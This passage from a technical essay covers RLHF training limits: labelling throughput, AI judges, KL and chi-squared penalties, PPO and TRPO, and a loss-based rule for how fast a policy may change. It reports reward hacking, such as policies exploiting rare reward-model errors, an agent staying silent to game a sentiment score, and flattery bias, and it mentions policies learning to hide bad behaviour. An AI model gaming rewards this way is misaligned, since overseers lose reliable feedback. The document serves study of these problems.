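As an illustration, suppose the policy can move d = 2 nats between refreshes, each refresh needs n = 20,000 labels, and labellers produce r = 5,000 labels a day. A refresh then takes four days, so the policy can move 0.5 nats a day. At the average labelling rate for Llama 2, it could move about 1.45 nats a day. If careful selection cut the number of labels per refresh to 2,000, the limit at 5,000 labels a day would be 5 nats a day. The values of d and n are invented, and real values would depend on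 the task and the reward model.

Delivering labels and refitting the reward model also take time. If they add three days, each refresh takes seven, and the limit falls to 0.29 nats a day. Doubling the number of labellers would then raise the limit only to 0.4 nats a day, because the three-day delay would remain.

The formula also assumes that training pauses while people judge the policy's answers. Suppose instead that training continues, and that all 20,000 labels cover answers from the start of the four days. The new reward model is then four days out of date when it is ready, and it has to last another four days until the next refresh. It must therefore cover eight days of change, which halves the limit to 0.25 nats a day.

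KL divergences also do not strictly add up across rounds. If a policy changes a choice between two answers from 50/50 to 90/10 and back, it moves 0.37 nats and then 0.51, but ends up where it began. When changes go in the same direction, the divergence between the first and last policies can be larger than the sum of the steps. Going from 50/50 to 80/20 is a move of 0.193 nats, and going from there to 95/5 is another 0.094. These add up to 0.287, but the final policy is 0.495 nats from the first.

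This difference can become large over many rounds. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the square root of the divergence grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If a policy moves 2 nats in the first round and keeps following this pattern, after four rounds it will be about (4 × √2)² = 32 nats from its starting point, rather than the 8 nats that four times the first round's movement would give. A policy can therefore stay close to the one that people last judged while moving far from the demonstrations.

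### AI judges as a substitute

When people cannot supply enough labels, developers can have an AI model compare the answers. In the illustration, an AI judge that made 200,000 comparisons a day would raise the limit from 0.5 to 20 nats a day. But these comparisons would keep the reward model up to date only with the AI judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

Many developers accept this trade-off. *RLHF Workflow* uses a preference model fitted to public datasets, explaining that open-source groups with limited resources usually cannot collect human feedback during training. Lambert reports that many teams new to the method rely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. It is not publicly known how much of the feedback for the latest leading models comes from people.

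A capable AI model does not automatically predict a particular group's preferences well. *Llama 2* compared GPT-4's choices with those of Meta's labellers. GPT-4 agreed with them on 58.6% of the helpfulness comparisons, while Meta's own helpfulness model agreed on 63.2%. For safety, the figures were 58.1% and 64.5%. GPT-4 is now an old model, but it was much more capable in general than Meta's reward models, which did better because they had learned from these labellers' earlier choices.

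Lambert notes that people can prefer long answers and flattery, and that models trained on their preferences can acquire the same biases. An AI judge trained on those preferences would probably pass the biases on.

Automatic judges also make mistakes that people would not. Meta's reward model for AI characters favoured English replies to messages in Hindi. To correct this, Nie and colleagues collected extra comparisons and gave the policy new training examples. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. In the Playhouse, Abramson and colleagues trained agents with automatic checks on six tasks. The agents did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from people.

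People can correct errors like these with relatively few labels if they choose well which examples to check. *RLTHF* (2025) describes a method that directs human labellers to examples that an AI model has probably mislabelled, then refits the reward model and repeats the process so that the labellers see different kinds of mistakes. This targeting is likely to work best when mistakes stand out from the rest of the data. If an AI judge makes the same mistake every time, the reward model may fit that mistake perfectly, and the method would then not flag it.

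Random checks can find consistent mistakes, but perhaps only after the mistakes have become common. Suppose people check 500 randomly chosen AI judgements in each round. If a trick that the AI overrates appears in one answer in 1,000, the sample has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it. Once reinforcement learning has spread the trick to one answer in ten, the sample will contain about 50 examples.

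Random checks do not help if the people doing them share the AI judge's blind spot. For answers too complex to compare directly, Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI model could explain why one answer is better and a person could check the explanation. This might help people notice errors they would otherwise miss, but a wrong explanation could also persuade them, as the invented evidence did in Wen and colleagues' disputed experiments.

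## Limits on how far and how fast the agent may change

When people cannot judge outputs any faster, developers can limit how much the policy changes. A step limit bounds the change in one update or round. A distance limit bounds or penalises the total change from the reference policy.

Many small changes to a policy can add up to a large one. If a step limit lets an answer's probability rise by at most a fifth of its current value in each batch of training, an answer that starts at 1% can reach 95% after 25 batches without breaking the limit. A distance limit could prevent this, but it would also prevent useful changes of the same size. All the limits described below depend on how much the policy has changed, and developers set them without measuring whether the reward model still scores the policy's behaviour correctly.

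### Mixing in a new policy gradually

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, presented conservative policy iteration. In each round, the program works out a "greedy" policy, which always takes the action that currently looks best, and mixes a little of it into the existing one:

new policy = (1 − α) · current policy + α · greedy policy.

If α is 0.05, the agent follows the greedy policy at one step in 20 on average. The program estimates which action is best by assuming that the agent otherwise behaves as it does now, so its estimates become less accurate as the agent deviates more often. The expected gain grows in proportion to α, while the possible harm from these inaccuracies grows with α². For example, if the gain is 0.2α and the harm is at most 5α², any α below 0.04 improves the policy. *Conservative and Greedy Approaches to Classification-Based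 Policy Iteration* gives this guaranteed improvement at each iteration as the method's advantage over switching to the greedy policy all at once.

Daumé, Langford and Marcu (2009), in *Search-based Structured Prediction*, used similar mixing for tasks such as labelling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. Their algorithm, SEARN, starts with a policy that looks up the right labels in the training data. The program has to replace this policy, because new sentences come without labels. In each round, it runs the current policy h on the training sentences and calculates what each possible choice would cost. It then trains a classifier h′ to make cheap choices and mixes it in:

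h_new = βh′ + (1 − β)h.

For a sequence of T choices, the expected loss L then satisfies

L(h_new) ≤ L(h) + Tβℓ + ½T²β²c,

where ℓ is the average extra cost of a choice by the new classifier, and c is the expected cost of the worst possible output. The proof counts how often the mixture uses the new classifier in one sequence. If it never does, nothing changes. It does so exactly once with probability at most Tβ, which adds ℓ on average. If it does so more than once, the calculated costs may no longer apply, so the proof assumes the worst possible output. The probability of this is at most ½T²β².

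With β = 1/T³ and 2T³ ln T rounds, the final policy doesn't use the starting policy at all, and its loss is at most

L(start) + 2Tℓ ln T + (1 + ln T)c/T,

where ℓ is now the average over all rounds. For a ten-word sentence this means about 4,600 rounds, and for a 20-word sentence about 48,000. Daumé and colleagues consider these settings pessimistic, because a new classifier usually agrees with the existing policy. In practice they choose β with separate development data.

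SEARN completely stops using its starting policy, yet its loss stays under control because the correct labels are always available. The program can use them to recalculate the loss that each choice leads to after every small change to the policy.

Ross and Bagnell applied the idea to imitation learning in an algorithm called SMILe. The starting policy, π₀, always does what the expert would do. In round n, the program trains a policy π̂ₙ to copy the expert in situations that the current mixture reaches, then gives it part of the expert's share:

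πₙ = πₙ₋₁ + α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹(π̂ₙ − π₀).

After n rounds, the expert's share is (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is 0.1, the share is 35% after ten rounds and 4% after thirty. With α on the order of 1/T² and about T² log T rounds, the extra loss grows nearly in proportion to T for some problems, whereas with cloning it grows in proportion to T² in the worst case. Ross and colleagues later preferred DAgger's single policy because some policies in a mixture are worse than others, which can make the agent unstable.

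### TRPO and PPO

Mixing policies is awkward for large networks because the agent has to keep every earlier policy. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) places the widely used algorithms TRPO and PPO in the same line of cautious methods.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits the KL divergence between successive policies. Let ρ be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's, and let A be the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the old policy's average. TRPO looks for the policy that

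maximises the average of ρ · A, subject to average KL(old, new) ≤ δ.

The average of ρ · A estimates the improvement using situations that the old policy reached. According to the theory behind TRPO,

true performance ≥ estimated performance − C · (largest KL divergence in any situation),

where C depends on the size of the advantages and how far ahead the agent looks. If a new policy makes the right-hand side higher than the old policy's performance, it must be better. The practical algorithm limits the average divergence instead of the largest, because the theoretical penalty would allow only tiny steps. It therefore loses the strict guarantee.

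Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is simpler. It maximises the average of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" keeps ρ within the stated range and ε is often 0.2. If an action is better than average, raising its probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit on that batch. If it is worse than average, lowering its probability by more than 20% brings none either. This removes the incentive to go further but does not strictly prevent it, since one network controls all the probabilities and an update for one action also changes others. PPO has no guarantee of improvement like the one in TRPO's theory.

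Limits on how far and how fast the agent may change keep the program's estimates of each action's advantage reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes the problem of unreliable estimates from that of a learned reward, which can be wrong even if the advantages are accurate. If a reward model overrates a confident tone, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) can raise the score at every step while the answers get worse.

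Slower change can still be useful. Jacob Hilton, one of Gao's co-authors on the overoptimisation experiments, has suggested that developers can remove the KL penalty from the reward if they tune PPO well, because PPO's limit on each update already controls the rate of change. Hilton was discussing language models that had been lightly optimised. With much longer training, a step limit alone would delay overoptimisation but not prevent it, so someone would still have to decide when to stop.

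### A penalty on total distance

The usual distance limit is a penalty. The policy π is trained to maximise

average R(y) − b · KL(π, reference),

so each nat of divergence has to bring at least b points of reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best policy. Differentiating with respect to the probability of an answer y gives

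R(y) − b · (ln(π(y)/reference(y)) + 1) + λ = 0,

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = reference(y) · exp(R(y)/b) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often between two answers, and one scores 2 points higher. The best policy chooses the higher-scoring answer 55% of the time if the KL penalty's weight, b, is 10, 88% if b is 1 and 98% if b is 0.5. The best policy never gives an answer that the reference policy never gives, but it can often give one that the reference policy gives very rarely. If b is 1 and an answer that the reference policy gives one time in a million scores 14 points higher than all the others, the best policy gives that answer about 55% of the time. The best policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then about 6.9 nats.

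Because it is hard to predict how far a given b will let the policy move, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted b during training. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, gives their rule:

error = (KL − target)/target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new b = b · (1 + 0.1 · error).

If the target is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the error is 0.5, which Ziegler's rule caps at 0.2, so the penalty coefficient b rises by 2%. Doubling b would take 35 such adjustments. The original PPO paper included a blunter version that doubled b when the divergence was well above a target and halved it when the divergence was well below. Ziegler's rule brings different training runs to about the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare. But someone has to choose the target in advance, and if the reward model becomes unreliable at 6 nats, the rule will still let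 the policy move to 10.

### Moving the reference policy

Developers can also update the reference policy during training. If they replace it with the current policy after each round, the penalty limits only the distance covered since the last replacement. Suppose the reward stays the same and the policy reaches the optimum each time. After n rounds, the policy is proportional to

original reference · exp(nR/b),

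which is the same as dividing b by n. In the example with b = 10, the better answer's probability rises from 50% to 55% in the first round and reaches 88% after ten. A distance limit with a moving reference therefore works much like a step limit.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested moving references with three direct alignment algorithms, including direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the policy to minimise

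loss = −log sigmoid(b · [ln(π(chosen)/reference(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/reference(rejected))]).

Direct preference optimization uses the usual reward model loss with b · ln(π(y)/reference(y)) in place of the score. The loss falls as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, but training often lowers the probability of both, which makes answers outside the dataset more likely. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected that this shift becomes hard to reverse as the loss flattens out, and that resetting the reference would help.

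The reference model can be updated during training in two ways. A "soft" update blends some of the policy's weights into the reference after every step, while a "hard" update copies the whole policy at fixed intervals. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with ordinary DPO had a win rate of 18.2%, adjusted for answer length. The rate was 27.3% with soft updates and 27.7% with hard updates. IPO improved from 14.4% to 29.5% (soft) and 28.1% (hard). KTO gained little, rising from 14.2% to 14.7% (soft) and 16.5% (hard).

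The best interval between updates to the reference model depended on the task. The Llama models did well with a hard update every 32 steps. But when a smaller model learned to summarise Reddit posts, ordinary DPO beat updating every 64 steps by 59.6% to 30.4%, with the rest ties. Updating every 512 steps beat ordinary DPO by 47.4% to 42.0%.

In tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and similar qualities, policies with a moving reference scored higher than ordinary ones at the same distance from the imitation-trained model. They could also move further from that model before their quality fell. This suggests that a large distance is not harmful in itself. But GPT-4 gave the scores, so the tests do not show how people would rate behaviour that far from the imitation-trained model.

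### Two views of what the penalty is for

Whether it makes sense to move the reference depends partly on the penalty's purpose. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in 2022 that training with a KL penalty is a form of Bayesian inference. In the formula for the best policy, the reference is the prior, exp(R/b) is the evidence, and the trained policy is the posterior. For example, if R is b times the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, the best policy is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

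Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring text, however varied the original model's writing was. Korbak and his co-authors see this as a flaw in the objective itself, because it would remain even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. In their example, a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" learned to repeat the word as often as possible, although one mention earned the full reward.

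Paul Christiano, who led the early Atari experiments, disagrees. He argues that if the reward measures what people want, the agent should usually choose the best action. If people want varied answers, developers should eventually put variety into the reward. He regards staying close to the original model as a useful shortcut because it encourages exploration and leaves time to update the reward model as the agent changes.

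Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, thinks it is very important for the trained model to be a conditioned version of the original. Hubinger attributes the disagreement to different expectations about feedback. If people will eventually be able to judge hard questions, such as whether an AI's statement is true, a better reward could replace the penalty. Hubinger doubts that people will be able to, and so considers closeness to existing human text an important protection against bad feedback.

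Christiano sees little reason to keep the original reference once the reward model is accurate for the new policy, while Hubinger thinks every replacement gives up some of the protection. But that protection also depends on whether a small KL divergence keeps the agent's behaviour close to the original.

### When rare errors are very large

Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes huge errors. They write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential function.

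Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. About one answer in a billion then has an error above 1,000. A new policy could give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 10 points or more, at a KL cost of roughly

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.000000001) − 0.01 ≈ 0.15 nats.

If one in 100,000 of the policy's answers instead had an error above a million, the gain would be at least as large, but the divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. A policy that chooses ever rarer and larger errors can raise its score without limit while its divergence shrinks towards zero. If the true value is not heavy-tailed, the policy's real improvement also shrinks towards zero.

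This does not work with light-tailed errors. If the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), both changes require a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, the true value the agent achieves grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Researchers found no clear sign of heavy tails in the open reward models they tested. One model's scores for 16,000 ordinary chat answers roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats from the original model and gained only about 0.02 points. But they could search only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

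The theorem shows only that bad policies with a small divergence exist. Reinforcement learning might not find them, because it learns from answers that the policy produces, and one-in-a-billion answers rarely appear. Developers can also cap the reward to rule out infinite scores, but in some tasks this causes a different problem. For instance, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to stop a loss from growing far beyond the cap.

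Light tails alone do not prevent overoptimisation, because errors may depend on quality. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers correctly but makes large random errors on average ones. Selecting for extreme scores then mostly selects average answers that the model overrates. Kwa and colleagues think a dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, although the open reward models appear light-tailed.

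### A limit on the whole behaviour distribution

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proved a guarantee using a different measure, the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ new(x) · (new(x)/old(x) − 1).

Here x is a situation together with the action taken in it, and the old policy is the reference. Their result also requires the reward model's score to have a positive correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Let g be the rise in the score and G the rise in the true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

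G ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

The bound follows from splitting the score into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The rise in the score, g, is then rG plus the rise in the remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − r² under the reference policy, so changing the policy can raise its average by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Subtracting this maximum from g and dividing by r gives the lower bound on G.

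When the correlation is 0.8 and the score rises by 0.9 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.375 standard deviations if χ² is 1, but it could fall by up to 0.375 if χ² is 4.

The chi-squared divergence (χ²) grows much faster than the KL divergence when a rare behaviour becomes common. In the heavy-tailed example, raising one-in-a-billion answers to 1% adds about 100,000 to χ². Targeting the rarer and larger errors adds about 100 million, even though the KL divergence falls.

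The guarantee also requires developers to compare behaviour distributions, not just the choice of action in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the true reward measured patients' health, but the reward used in training prioritised cutting the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at every step changed the action probabilities only slightly, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

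They tested both kinds of penalty in five settings. The table shows median true rewards, where higher is better:

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on behaviour distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
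| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The gain was small for the chatbot, where the whole answer counts as a single action and the two ways of comparing policies are the same. The two comparisons differ for an agent that takes many steps, because its early actions affect the situations it faces later.

For these figures, the researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength for each method. Developers usually can't measure the true reward, and they would also have to estimate r. In the multi-step tasks, a separate network estimates the divergence, so the proof does not fully apply to the practical method. The chi-squared penalty also discourages good behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, raising that rate to 10% adds about 10,000 to χ².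 The method therefore suits a reference policy that is already fairly capable.

### Closeness to an imitator

A distance limit usually keeps the agent close to a model of people, which may not keep it close to the people themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose a person would never take a certain action, but the imitation-trained policy takes it 1% of the time. KL(person, imitator) is only about 0.01 nats, so the imitation looks good. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it, but KL(agent, person) is infinite because the agent sometimes does what the person never would.

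Cohen and colleagues mainly argue that a careful imitator has to give many actions some probability in situations the training data does not cover, because it cannot be sure what a person would do there. Reinforcement learning can then make the high-scoring actions more common. They analyse this with an ideal imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight.

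For any program that fits the data, a slightly longer one fits equally well by behaving the same until some new event happens and maximising reward afterwards. If describing the event and the switch takes k extra bits, the longer program has at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the original. An agent that adopts the new behaviour then diverges from the imitator by at most about k · ln 2 nats in total, or 14 nats for 20 bits. This limit stays the same however long the agent continues after the switch.

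More data helps very slowly, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the limit needed to exclude such behaviour loosens more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

Researchers tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a sentiment model rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. The same Mixtral model wrote the student's replies and served as the reference policy. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

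The agent learned to give empty replies. The student then often did the same, and the sentiment model gave empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. Much of the divergence came from the first few replies, after which further silence added little because Mixtral predicted that the pattern would continue. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%.

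A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference policy does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would stay silent like this, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from people's than from Mixtral's. Longer conversations with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but silence was at least as common in them.

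The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can amplify simple behaviour that an imitator cannot rule out. The theory assumes that maximising reward generally leads to simple behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show this. Real language models are also far from the ideal imitator in the proof.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. As long as the set includes a correct model, an agent's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person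 for help.

Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Developers could approximate it with several trained networks, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. A limit this strict would also prevent the agent from using good methods that a person would never use.

### Practice in 2026

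Many developers have stopped using the KL penalty. According to Lambert, they often train reasoning models without it so that the models can learn more. The reward for these models typically comes from automatic checks, which are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models. The GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 and K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

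Training without a penalty does not necessarily move the policy far from its starting point. Lambert cites research showing that reinforcement learning on a policy's own outputs tends to find solutions close to the original policy. Removing the penalty can still hurt training. When Lambert and colleagues trained TMax, an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. In Pu and colleagues' AppWorld experiments, by contrast, a small penalty improved the results.

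For agents that use tools, developers now put more effort into limiting drift from the sampling policy, the version that produced the training data. An attempt may take more than 20 turns, and the policy can change before it ends. The software that generates the text may also calculate slightly different probabilities from the training software. In the TMax experiments, training became less stable when attempts went beyond ten turns, but this instability did not appear with fewer than five.

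PPO's clipping works poorly here because it depends only on probability ratios. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005, the ratio is 5, far outside the usual range, although the policy has barely changed. A rise from 0.50 to 0.59 is a much larger change, but its ratio of 1.18 is within the range. A newer method, DPPO, measures how much probability has moved and excludes tokens where it has moved too much. GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use related filters.

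Total variation, the measure that DPPO uses, would be a poor limit on distance from the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that if it is the only restriction, the policy raises the probability only of actions that maximise the reward, however unlikely they were under the reference policy. DPPO instead uses it to make sure that recent attempts still provide valid training data for the current policy. If the reward comes from a model of human judgement, recent attempts can pass this test even when people have not judged anything like them.

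## Tying the speed of change to the reward model's loss

A fixed limit on how much a policy can change stays the same whether or not the reward model is accurate. A limit tied to the reward model's loss would let the policy change faster while the model still predicts how people judge the policy's current behaviour, and would stop the policy from changing when those predictions get worse.

### Letting the reward model keep up

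Christiano gave the basic reason for such a limit when he disagreed with Korbak about the KL penalty. One of his main reasons for the penalty was that it slows the policy's change enough for the reward model to keep up. More speculatively, he suggested that slow change might also protect the judgement of the people giving feedback. He did not propose a speed, and thought a wide range of settings would work at the time.

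Casper and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in deciding when to collect new labels. Training too little between batches wastes information in the labels, while training too much takes the policy into regions where the reward model is unreliable. They suggest monitoring the KL divergence or the disagreement among several reward models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes practical training as moving the policy enough to improve it while keeping it where the reward model is reliable.

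One researcher made a more explicit suggestion in an online discussion about how robust reward models need to be. It was to train a policy on the current reward model, collect human feedback on the result, and then roll the policy back to its last checkpoint. Training would repeat from there with a refitted reward model, and move on only when the reward model's scores matched people's judgments. The researcher expected this to need many more labels than ordinary training, but thought it could avoid ever rewarding behaviour that people would reject.

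Another participant doubted that rolling back would make the policy any safer, arguing that if later feedback corrects the policy anyway, a temporary mistake only wastes some labels. The first researcher was not convinced that later feedback would correct the policy. Training might not remove bad behaviour once the policy had learned it, the researcher worried, and might instead teach the policy to hide it.

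There appears to be no published method that sets the policy's KL allowance from the reward model's measured loss, and no published experiment that tests such a rule. The rule below is a reconstruction from Christiano's comment.

### A rule based on measured loss

Each feedback round would work as follows:

1. The current policy writes pairs of answers to new prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
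3. The program computes the reward model's average loss on these choices before using any of them for training.
4. If the loss is below a set tolerance, the program converts the margin into a KL allowance. It then trains the policy until it has moved that far from the policy that people have just judged.
5. If there is no margin, the policy stays as it is. The program refits the reward model to the old and new choices, and people judge more pairs until the loss on pairs kept out of training is below the tolerance.

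The program measures each allowance from the latest judged policy, so it limits the size of each step but not the total distance from the demonstrations.

To convert the margin into an allowance, the program needs to know how much the loss can rise when the policy changes. Suppose the loss on a single comparison is always between 0 and C. Its average under two policies can then differ by at most C times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality states that

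total variation ≤ √(KL/2).

A comparison contains two answers that the policy writes independently, so the KL divergence for pairs is twice the divergence for single answers. The 2s cancel, which gives

new loss ≤ old loss + C · √KL.

With many prompts, KL is the average over prompts. The bound still holds, because the average of the square roots of several numbers is never larger than the square root of the average of those numbers. The bound assumes that the prompts stay the same, and that people make the same choice between two answers whichever policy wrote them.

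Solving for the divergence gives the rule

KL allowance = ((tolerance − measured loss) / C)².

If the loss is 0.55, the tolerance is 0.60 and C is 2, the allowance is (0.05/2)² = 0.000625 nats. The usual log loss has no maximum, so the developer has to create one by capping the difference between the two answers' scores. For C = 2, the cap is about 1.85, so the reward model never gives either answer less than a 13.5% chance of being preferred.

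An allowance of 0.000625 nats only lets the policy change a 50/50 choice to about 51.8/48.2. If the square root of the divergence grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it did with training steps in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy needs about 126 rounds to move 10 nats. With weekly labelling, that would take well over two years.

### Less cautious allowances

Pinsker's bound is so strict because it covers the worst change, in which the policy stops producing pairs with a loss of 0 and produces pairs with a loss of C instead. This is unlikely to happen in real training.

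One alternative uses the standard deviation of the losses instead of their maximum. By the reasoning Laidlaw and colleagues applied to rewards, the average loss can rise by at most this standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the old and new pairs. If the standard deviation is 0.5, keeping the rise within 0.05 allows a divergence of 0.01 for pairs, or about 0.005 for single answers. For small changes, the single-answer limit corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.0025 nats, which is four times the allowance from Pinsker's inequality but still very small.

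Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a related bound for the scores themselves. If the true reward and the reward model's score are both between 0 and 1, then

average error under the new policy ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error on the training distribution),

where χ² measures how far the new policy's prompts and answers are from those used to train the reward model. If the typical error (the second square root) is 0.1, the bound is 0.14 when χ² is 1 and 0.2 when it is 3. By the time χ² reaches 99, it is 1, which is no information at all. Unlike Pinsker's bound, this one multiplies the existing error, so a more accurate reward model earns the policy more room to move. But developers usually can't observe the error, because people's choices between answers do not reveal the true reward of each one.

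Tang and colleagues also separate the effect of new prompts from the effect of a new policy. At worst the two effects multiply, so a factor of 1.5 from prompts and 2 from the policy can triple the error. Limiting how much the policy changes controls only the policy's factor.

In practice, a developer would probably estimate the rise in loss from earlier rounds. Suppose the policy moved 0.25 nats in the last round and the loss rose from 0.55 to 0.57. Dividing the rise of 0.02 by the square root of 0.25 gives a rate of 0.04. After a refit has brought the loss back to 0.55, a margin of 0.05 would allow (0.05/0.04)² = 1.56 nats, 2,500 times the worst-case figure. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the allowance depends on the estimated rate. The larger allowance does not guarantee that the loss will stay within the margin, since the next 1.56 nats may take the policy somewhere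 quite different from the last 0.25.

### What it costs to measure the loss

People's choices vary, so a measured loss is only an estimate. If the losses on single comparisons have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over n comparisons has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Measuring the average loss to within 0.01 at two standard errors takes 10,000 comparisons, which is two days' work for labellers who produce 5,000 a day. Measuring it to within 0.05 takes 400, but an error of that size is no smaller than the whole margin in the example.

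A careful developer would base the allowance on the upper end of the loss estimate, two standard errors above the measured value. With 10,000 comparisons and a measured loss of 0.55, the upper end is 0.56, and the allowance falls from 0.000625 to 0.0004 nats. With 400 comparisons, the upper end is 0.60, so the policy can't move. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses this kind of upper limit to decide whether a newly trained model passes a safety test. The true loss will still exceed the two-standard-error limit in about one round in 44, and over 100 independent rounds there is a 90% chance that this happens at least once.

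Once the program has measured the loss on the labels, it can use them for training, so a developer who already collects comparisons in every round needs little extra data for the first measurement. Checking the refitted model, however, leaves fewer labels for training.

The reward model's loss is probably higher on pairs chosen to be informative, as Asghari and colleagues chose them, than on the policy's answers in general. The developer would therefore need a separate random sample to measure the loss and set the allowance.

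Signals that need no new labels could help between measurements. *InfoRM* (2024) presents an indicator that detects overoptimisation from the reward model's internal representation of the policy's answers. If the indicator changes suddenly, the developer could collect comparisons early. It couldn't replace the comparisons, since an unusual answer may be better or worse than the usual ones.

### Setting the limit from a measured risk

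*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method most similar to this rule. The developer states how often the agent may break a constraint, and the program calculates how far the policy may move. This replaces the usual practice of trying several KL penalties to see what each one does.

The method starts with a safe policy, which breaks the constraint acceptably rarely, and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. It combines them by giving each action a probability proportional to

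min(optimised(a), β · safe(a)).

The combined policy matches the safe policy when β is very small and the optimised policy when β is large. Suppose the safe policy chooses action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, while the optimised policy chooses A 20% and B 80%. The combined policy then chooses B a third of the time when β is 1 and half the time when β is 2. If A breaks the constraint in 5% of cases and B in 50%, the combined policy breaks it in 20% of cases when β is 1 and 27.5% when β is 2. A developer who tolerates a rate of at most 20% therefore cannot raise β above 1.

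The program estimates these rates from the recorded actions of earlier policies, giving more weight to actions that the new policy would take more often, much as Ackermann and colleagues reweight comparisons. It raises β from a low value and stops before the first value that fails. Picking the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose risk the data happen to underestimate, so the program counts the next, unseen action as if it had the largest possible loss.

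With exact weights, the expected loss is at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε,

where α is the tolerated loss, B is the largest possible loss, and ε measures how much the choice of β depends on any single data point. The practical version only approximates the weights.

In one experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters designed sequences of 32 symbols in a simplified version of protein design where some sequences were infeasible. Without the limit, the infeasible share soon rose above 80%, but the limit let the developers control that share directly. Moderate limits, with tolerances above 60%, also led to slightly better designs, probably because the program wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

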